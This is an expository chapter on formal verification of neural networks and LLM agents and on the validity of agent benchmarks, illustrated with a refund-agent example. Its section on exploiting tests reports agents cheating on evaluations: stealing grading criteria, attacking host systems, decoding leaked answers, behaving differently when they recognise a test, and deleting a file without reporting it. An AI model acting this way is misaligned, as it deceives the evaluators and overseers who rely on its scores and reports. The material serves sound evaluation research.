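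One half of the proof is easy. If somebody proposes a bad input, running the network once will confirm it. For the other half, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any instance of a famously hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause whose three terms are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

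$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

If all three terms are 0, the maximum is 1 and $y$ is 0. If at least one term is 1, the maximum is 0 and $y$ is 1. Adding the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ exactly when every clause is true. A method that could quickly determine, for any given network, whether it can produce a particular output would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The number of cases makes the proof hard. Once we know which ReLUs pass on their sum and which give zero, the rest is linear algebra, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations. For 300 ReLUs, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

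Even so, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, 45 prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. They showed, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it cannot show that a particular network is too hard to verify. Judging that requires looking at what verifiers manage in practice.

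The best record is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some of its networks were:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for everything in a box around one sentence's rewordings |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice across a range of flight situations |
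| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class when each pixel of one image changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class when one or more pixels of one image change |

The number of parameters (learned weights) is only part of what makes a check hard. VGGNet16 is large, but each property concerns a single photograph and altered versions of it. The vision transformers are closest in design to LLMs, but their proposers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component so that verifiers might be able to check them. Verifiers can fail even on networks trained to be provably robust. For another set of problems, the competition's leading verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each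 of 60,000 properties of six such networks and failed to settle 2,994 of the properties.

The sentence classifier comes closest to the refund agent's situation, but a large gap remains. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, took the smallest box containing all their lists, and tried to prove that the classifier treats every point in the box alike. Such a proof covers neither the language model that produces the numbers nor rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

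Some work has been done on real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and checks whether its next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input shift very slightly. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some of its certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 150 trials on GPT-2, but the share of cases it could certify at one size of shift fell from 54% to 40%. Because trials determined the factor, these certificates depend partly on testing.

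The formula for the refund rule covers every possible conversation, and its output is a whole reply or tool call. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The competition results support this. The obstacle is scale, but no theorem shows that it is permanent.

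Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verifiers often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This matters for an LLM because rounding occasionally changes which token it chooses. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten their rules because the validity of some counterexamples close to a boundary depends on how the software does its arithmetic. The verifiers also have ordinary bugs. On the main set of problems, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. One early-stage entry did so 955 times and the winner once. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

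### Claims that verification is impossible

Some writers go further and say that verifying AI is mathematically impossible, often citing Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the satellite researchers did. The theorem also depends on programs being able to run forever with unlimited memory, whereas a single run of an LLM has a limited input and a fixed amount of arithmetic. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{4814}$ inputs of full length. A computer could in principle answer the question by trying every input, although no computer will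 ever finish. The same is true of a whole refund session if the scaffold limits its length.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant when an agent writes and runs its own programs, because the question is then about arbitrary programs. A checker can still handle this by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, though this means rejecting some safe ones.

Other claims have weaker support. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible, and supports this partly with quoted intuitions, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that "provably safe" general AI is feasible. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work showing that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. Like the result for ReLU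 networks, this concerns worst-case computation time.

### Modelling customers, tools and the web

A proof of the refund rule might not need a model of customers, because the formula above covers every text, whoever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for systems that interact with people. The model lists a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to show that the requirement holds for each one. AJPF did this by letting the environment supply any combination of inputs.

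This makes the statement much harder to satisfy, because it must now hold for the most cunning message anyone could write. It may be false for today's LLM agents. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The agent that disclosed Sofia Li's order without authenticating her had not been tricked. If the statement is false, even a perfect verifier could not prove it and could at most give the shop a counterexample.

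A developer might therefore settle for a guarantee about ordinary customers and ordinary tools, but that again requires a model of those customers and tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents with reworded requests ("cancel my subscription" and "end my plan"), renamed tool parameters, data fields in a different order, tools that time out, and malformed responses. The model would have to include variations like these. A tester can sample from them, but a proof needs an exact boundary around them, and nobody knows how to define one for ordinary English.

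Requirements about outcomes, such as "customers who are owed money get it", also need a model of events outside the conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly errors in such a model can add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With one error in a thousand steps and a run of a thousand steps, this guarantees only about 37%.

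### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification according to the model. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and automated red-teaming score between 1 and 5, and only levels 8 and above, where there is a definite bound on what the check has missed, count as strong guarantees. They argue against relying on tests because testers can overlook a failure that an attacker later finds, and because a developer could plant a trigger that is practically undetectable. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

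Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a proof is useful even if its author is untrustworthy, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore insist that an AI system they do not understand supply a proof with every action it recommends. The proof would then have to establish a fact about each action rather than about the network. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) takes a related approach, treating the LLM as an adversary that may request anything and proving facts only about the code around it.

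Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs are about systems of symbols rather than the physical world. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check for internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that refuse to make DNA without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In practice, users of online services also cannot tell whether the system answering them is the one the proof covers. Hatfield-Dodds argues that relying on a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality.

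Defenders say some of this criticism addresses claims they do not make. One commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, a far narrower aim than proving arbitrary DNA harmless. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can include probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. That is an advantage, but the written assumptions can still be wrong.

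The two sides still disagree most about modelling people. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the position paper's co-authors, asked how anyone would construct a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology. Such a model would have to include everything a person might do and still exclude enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

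They agree much more about ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Dickson wants more verification of code, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs. "No refund without a successful identity check" is a requirement of this kind, provided that a program, not the LLM, makes the final decision on refunds.

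### When AI systems can find the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of verified software into four steps: discovering a method, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones. Since then, AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, so a computer can check every step.

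AI has also begun to help verify networks. The runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code. It settled 3,108 problems, while the winner settled 3,164. A shortage of people who can write proofs and verifiers is no longer a good reason to think verification will fail.

A better prover helps only if there is a proof short enough to find. Famous conjectures often turn out to have proofs that fit in a paper, but the shortest proof that a network with billions of trained weights obeys a rule may be nearly as long as the full calculation. The NP-completeness result implies that some ReLU networks satisfy their properties but have no proof of manageable length, unless the problem classes NP and coNP are the same, which most theorists believe they are not. Whether this is true of LLMs is unknown. Developers might avoid the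 problem by training networks to be easy to verify, or by having AI write ordinary code for the most important decisions.

Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw little evidence that it would help as much with modelling the world or specifying what people want. The Olympiad result does not settle whether it would, because people translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof started. A shop's policy is likewise written in English, and someone has to turn it into a formula.

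LLMs can do this translation, but they may produce a grammatical formula that means the wrong thing. In the Planetarium benchmark, models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating such problems. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The models were older than today's, so these figures are evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is now.

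For the refund rule, a plausible mistranslation is

$$F\,\textit{refund} \to F\,\textit{verified}$$

which means that if the agent ever pays a refund, it also verifies the customer at some point. An agent that pays first and checks afterwards satisfies this formula. Lean would accept a correct proof of it without complaint, since a proof checker has no access to what the shop meant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Here it could produce a run in which the refund comes before the check, and ask someone at the shop whether that should be allowed.

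## Benchmarks: what an agent's score measures

A developer who can't prove how an LLM agent will behave in every conversation can still run it through many conversations and count how often it succeeds. A benchmark makes these counts comparable by fixing the tasks, the agent's environment, and the grader (the program, person or language model that decides whether a run succeeded). An agent's score is usually the share of tasks it passes, and it depends on both how good the agent is and how well the benchmark works.

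### One refund task from start to finish

Yehudai and colleagues call $\tau$-bench the dominant benchmark for conversational agents. The company Sierra released it in 2024, and $\tau^2$-Bench extends it. A refund task of the same kind has five parts:

- The task itself consists of an instruction for the customer, a starting database, and a record of how the database should look at the end.
- The environment is a simulated shop, made up mainly of a database of customers, orders and payments. The shop's written policy goes into the agent's prompt.
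- The tools are functions such as `verify_identity`, `lookup_order` and `process_refund`, through which the agent reads and changes the database.
- The simulated user is a second LLM that plays the customer. It has the customer's instruction but no access to the database.
- The grader is a short program that runs after the conversation ends.

Suppose the customer's instruction reads: "You are Ann Lee, zip code 60614. The mug in order 17 arrived cracked, and you want your 24 dollars back. You do not remember which email address you used." The run then goes as follows:

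1. The benchmark software loads a fresh copy of the database, in which order 17 belongs to Ann Lee and has the status "delivered".
2. The simulated user writes that the mug arrived broken and asks for a refund.
3. The agent asks for an email address, or a name and zip code. The simulated user gives the name and zip code.
4. The agent calls `verify_identity`, which returns a match, then `lookup_order`, then `process_refund`. The last call changes the order's status to "refunded" and records a payment of 24 dollars to Ann's card.
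5. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the simulated user ends the conversation.
6. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, which the benchmark's designers produced by running a reference list of correct calls on another fresh copy.

With $D$ for the contents of the database, the check is

$$\textit{pass} \iff D_{\text{final}} = D_{\text{expected}}$$

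Because the grader compares the whole database, it catches side effects. The symbolic agent that could pay the same refund twice would fail this comparison, although it satisfied the refund rule. Some tasks also require the agent's replies to include a particular fact, such as the amount refunded, and the grader searches the text for it.

The simulated user, a second LLM, also makes errors. If it gives the wrong zip code, `verify_identity` returns no match, the agent correctly declines the request, and the grader records a failure.

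### Grading the outcome and grading the trace

Comparing the agent's final database with the expected one checks only the outcome. An agent that refunds a customer and only then verifies her identity therefore passes, even though it would have refunded anyone who knew the order number. Yehudai and colleagues criticise $\tau$-bench because its end-to-end scores do not reflect such policy violations along the way.

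A trace grader reads the sequence of calls and can apply the refund rule directly. The two kinds of grading give these verdicts on five possible runs:

| Customer | What the agent does | Outcome | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | verifies, then refunds | pass | obeyed |
| Ann | refunds, then verifies | pass | broken |
| Impostor | checks, gets no match, declines | pass | obeyed |
| Impostor | refunds without checking | fail | broken |
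| Impostor | nothing at all | pass | obeyed |

In the last run, the agent never replies or calls a tool. An impostor is asking for money, so the database should stay unchanged, and it does. The refund rule is a safety property, so inaction cannot break it. The benchmark would need another requirement to fail this run, for example that the agent attempts an identity check and tells the customer the result.

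Trace grading can also be too strict. If the grader requires the exact reference sequence of calls, it fails an agent that harmlessly looks up the order twice. Checking a property avoids this, because any sequence that satisfies it passes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends reporting three separate results for each run: whether the tool calls were correct, whether the agent completed the task, and whether the outcome was right. The early refund to Ann could then fail on its tool calls and pass on its outcome.

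### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that a benchmark must meet for its scores to mean what people take them to mean. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they form a chain:

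$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{grader passes the run}$$

Each link can break in two directions, as some possible faults in the refund benchmark illustrate:

| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | `lookup_order` returns the owner's name and zip code, so the agent can "verify" anyone without asking | The database has no zip code for Ann, so no agent can verify her |
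| Outcome validity | The grader looks only at order 17 and misses a second refund on order 18 | The expected record gives the reason as "damaged", and the agent entered "broken" |

Some of the airline tasks in $\tau$-bench are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. In their best-known result, Zhu and colleagues found that a trivial "agent" that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35%. The GPT-4o agent must therefore have failed some tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, presumably because it made a change it should have refused. Agents with quite different levels of skill at airline service could score 35%. Publishing the do-nothing score beside every other score would at least warn readers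 of this problem.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed too many cases. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, overstated performance by 5.2% because of faulty text matching.

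The benchmarks misestimated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. If an agent can do 20% of the tasks but scores 40%, the overestimate is 20 percentage points, or 100% of the true figure. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development. This reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

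Much of the checklist is practical advice, such as wiping all data between tasks and keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. KernelBench had left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a program could find them by reading past the end of its own data. Designers can also write an automatic solver to show that each task has a solution. If agents fail only the easy tasks in a trial run, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those may have a shortcut.

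Even a small fault in a benchmark can change its rankings. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to repair real problems in open-source software, and the benchmark runs tests on the repaired code. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair, which made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

### Faults that later audits found

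In 2026 several research teams examined benchmarks as software and found faults in parts that users of a score rarely look at, such as the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records, that returns a message saying the agent's request was "accepted and executed successfully". No code in the benchmark carries out the request, so the record never changes, and the grader scores the agent's message instead. A shop that tested its agent with a similar fake `process_refund` would learn whether the agent can format a request, but not how it handles what happens next, such as whether it notices that a refund failed. The same audit checked all 25 tools in one part of AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark, and found that at least five behaved differently from their descriptions.

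Graders can also reward correct formatting over correct content. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested one benchmark's published scorer on ready-made submissions. One contained 2,345 invented records in the correct format, and another contained the true records. Both scored 0.987 out of 1. The invented records scored zero when compared directly with the true ones.

Errors in the other direction make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. It audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected a success, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. Because the sample contained only failures, the audit does not show how many passes were wrong or whether the overall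 scores were too high or too low.

People have found most of these faults by hand, which is slow. Suh and colleagues, in *AgentSuite* (2026), describe an automated alternative called COBA (Component-based Benchmark Auditing). They observed that many errors are mismatches between parts that look fine separately. In the refund task, the instruction might mention a mug while order 17 contains a lamp, or the policy might forbid a refund that the expected database includes. COBA checks the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules, first with fixed rules and then with an LLM. Its verdicts closely matched those of expert reviewers, and it found problems that people had difficulty catching. Suh and colleagues also found that flawed tasks can change how models compare. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) audits benchmarks automatically before release, when there are no published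 scores for a correction to invalidate.

Automated audits also miss defects. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* describes an audit of twelve more AgentDojo tools, done with no advance knowledge of which were faulty. The audit found a defect that nobody had reported, but the part of its checker that reads code without running it had missed that defect.

### Agents that exploit the test

The faults described so far would distort scores even if every agent attempted every task honestly, but many agents also look for ways around the task. Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when an agent satisfies the grader in a way that the task's designers explicitly forbade or did not intend. Neither term need imply that the agent intends to deceive.

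The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, where a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking the computer the model was running on, and probing the test software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

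In one of the clearest cases, the task was invalid because AISI had misconfigured it so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. An impossible task can therefore lead an agent to look for another way to pass, as well as lowering its score.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes similar behaviour in an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On an early version of a programming benchmark called MirrorCode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, often by trying to steal the grading criteria from the test software.

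Rates like this depend heavily on the set-up. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work, and at least one model never took them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents built on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, though some may have read the instructions as permission. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. A shared log of earlier attempts, which many teams of agents use, can therefore change what a benchmark measures.

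Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI instead uses an LLM to screen the traces and has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results. It treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the screening may miss some cases.

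In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to detect exploits automatically by planting shortcuts that leave a definite sign when used. For example, a tester could leave a file of expected answers that no legitimate solution needs, and count the runs in which the agent opens it. This shows clearly whether an agent used the planted shortcut, but it cannot count exploits the tester did not think of.

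### Answers the model has already seen

A model may also pass a benchmark because its training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem called training-data contamination. If a model had trained on the refund benchmark, it might reproduce the right calls for Ann Lee and order 17 from memory and still mishandle a new customer. Its passes would be counted correctly, but the score would be a misleading measure of its skill.

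SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real past problems in public software, so later versions of the same software contain the solutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, pointed out that an agent can cheat by looking up the newer code during the test. A model could also have seen that code in training. This is harder to detect, because a download appears in the agent's trace, while a solution recalled from training looks the same as one the model worked out.

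An agent with internet access can sometimes find a benchmark's answers online, even when those answers are encoded. On 40 hacking tasks from the benchmark Cybench, the Center found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution it had found online to solve a task, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did so. MIRI's survey reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from, found the encoded answers online and decoded them.

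Evaluators can write new tasks after a model's training ends, update a benchmark continuously, or keep the tasks secret. But the audits that found the do-nothing result, the fake medical tool and the scorer that accepted invented records all required access to the benchmark's code or tasks. When a company keeps its tasks private, outsiders have to trust that it has checked for such faults itself.

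### Language models as graders

A few lines of code can check the refund rule, but no simple program can tell whether "your refund should arrive by Friday" claims more than the agent's observations support. People can, but reading thousands of traces is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an LLM as the grader. The LLM receives the trace and a written standard and outputs a verdict.

To find out whether such a grader is any good, researchers have people label the same runs and compare the labels. National AI safety institutes and government bodies from eight countries, together with the European Commission, used this method in a joint exercise on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, define its main measure for model graders as

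$$\text{discrepancy rate} = \frac{\text{runs on which the person and the model disagree}}{\text{runs that the person could label}}$$

A low discrepancy rate can hide a useless grader. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund runs break the rule. A grader that passes every run disagrees with the human labels only 5% of the time, yet it misses every violation. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of runs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each one passes a run, then

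$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The grader that passes everything has $p_o = 0.95$ and $p_e = 0.95$, so its kappa is 0. For a rule like the refund rule, a shop should also measure the share of known violations that the grader caught.

In the joint exercise, the human annotators could see the model graders' verdicts while making their own decisions, which may have made the two sets of labels agree more often. The discrepancy rate compares only pass and fail, so if a person recorded partial completion of a harmful task and the model recorded full completion, they counted as agreeing. The rate also leaves out runs that people could not classify, which are likely to include the hardest ones. The tests ran in nine languages, although the developer of one of the two grading models claims support only for English. The institutes used two graders because their previous exercise had only one,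 which left them nothing to compare it with.

Model graders work best when the violation is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents the chance to cheat by writing the expected test answers into their programs or by editing the test files. Comparing an LLM grader with human review, they found that the grader was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden extra tests added very little. A forged answer in a short program is easier to recognise than an overconfident promise in a long conversation, so a shop would have to check its grader again on its own traces. An LLM grader could also be misled by text the agent wrote, such as a confident but false statement that the identity check had succeeded. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist's criteria therefore include evidence of a model grader's accuracy and a design that resists manipulation.

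### Scores for safety

Most benchmarks reward completed tasks, while a safety benchmark measures whether the agent avoids harm. Agent-SafetyBench, an early large safety benchmark, appeared in December 2024 with 2,000 test cases. None of the 16 agents its developers tested scored above 60% for safety. Those agents used models that are now several generations old, so the result is mainly historical, but the tasks remain in use. The joint exercise took 31 of its tasks from Agent-SafetyBench.

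The definition of safe behaviour depends on the task. In the joint exercise, an agent passed a task with a malicious request, such as retrieving someone else's chat history, only if it refused. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything. On some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not operate the tools. A low pass rate can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. A low safe success rate, which is the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation, is similarly ambiguous, but an agent cannot easily achieve a high one by doing nothing.

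The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models but keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

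| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures support the conclusion that, on Gray Swan's tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. They are much weaker evidence for ranking models that score a few points apart. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, a range of true rates compatible with the test runs. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A shop buying a model would want to know which pattern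 it had, especially if the one bad scenario involved skipped checks. The benchmark counts only cheating, so an agent that did no work would score 0%, the best possible result.

A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The experiment was quick, and its author calls it tentative. A low cheating score might therefore partly reflect recognition of the test, and real customers' prompts would not include such a line.

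The shop's agent has its own prompt, tools and policy, so it differs from any agent on a public leaderboard. A good public score is a reason to try a model, and a recorded violation is solid evidence that the model can commit one. To learn how its own agent handles the refund rule, the shop has to build tasks from its own tools and policy, including some with impostors and forgetful customers, and grade both the final database and the order of the calls. It should also run the do-nothing agent first, to find out how much of the score an agent can get without taking any action.

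## What test runs say about later runs

Suppose the shop builds its own refund benchmark, and the agent handles 300 simulated conversations without a single early refund. The shop cares about the next conversation, with a real customer. To conclude anything about it from the 300 tests, the shop needs two premises:

1. The test included enough independent runs to limit how high the agent's failure rate could be.
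2. The test runs come from the same distribution as the real ones, which means that every kind of conversation is as common in the test as it will be in use.

If both premises are true and the grader makes no errors, the limit on the failure rate in the tests also applies to the shop's real conversations.

### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators who run each task several times can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. The developers of $\tau$-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

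$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is only 43%. Which measure to use depends on what happens to failed attempts. Pass@8 suits a programmer who asks for eight versions of a program, keeps one that works and deletes the rest. Pass^8 suits a shop whose agent handles payments, because the shop can't discard a conversation in which the agent paid the wrong person. An impostor can also keep trying. If the agent turns an impostor away 99% of the time, the chance that it does so a hundred times in a row is 37%.

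The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. An agent could also average 90% by always succeeding at nine kinds of request and always failing at the tenth. Its pass^8 and pass@8 would then both be 90%. A shop would probably prefer this agent, because the shop could send the tenth kind of request to its staff.

If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the standard estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 9/45, or 20%. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only nine of them leave out the failure. Putting the observed 90% into the formula $p^k$ gives 43%, but estimates made that way are too high on average.

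*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between occasional and consistent success on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question.

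Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these easy questions are not typical. The results show how much a single-try score can miss, but not how often the models fail at easy questions in general. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so this weakness would affect a refund agent only if it had to judge photographs of broken mugs.

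### Measuring an agent's reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors ask for more than a high success rate. Rabanser and colleagues adapted their practice to agents and defined twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is how closely repeated runs of a task agree in their outcome, their actions and their cost.
- Robustness is how much of the agent's success rate survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
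- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks stated constraints, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The measure of outcome consistency is the average of $(2s-1)^2$ over all the tasks, where $s$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never completes it, and 0.36 if the agent completes it in four of five runs. Readers also need the success rate, because an agent that does nothing may be perfectly consistent.

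The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for a general assistant, and from the airline section of $\tau$-bench, where the team used 26 tasks and left out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Over those two years, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on $\tau$-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

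Most of the agents coped well when tools failed or formats changed, but some did considerably worse when the instructions were reworded. The agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more, and the refund rule depends on that order.

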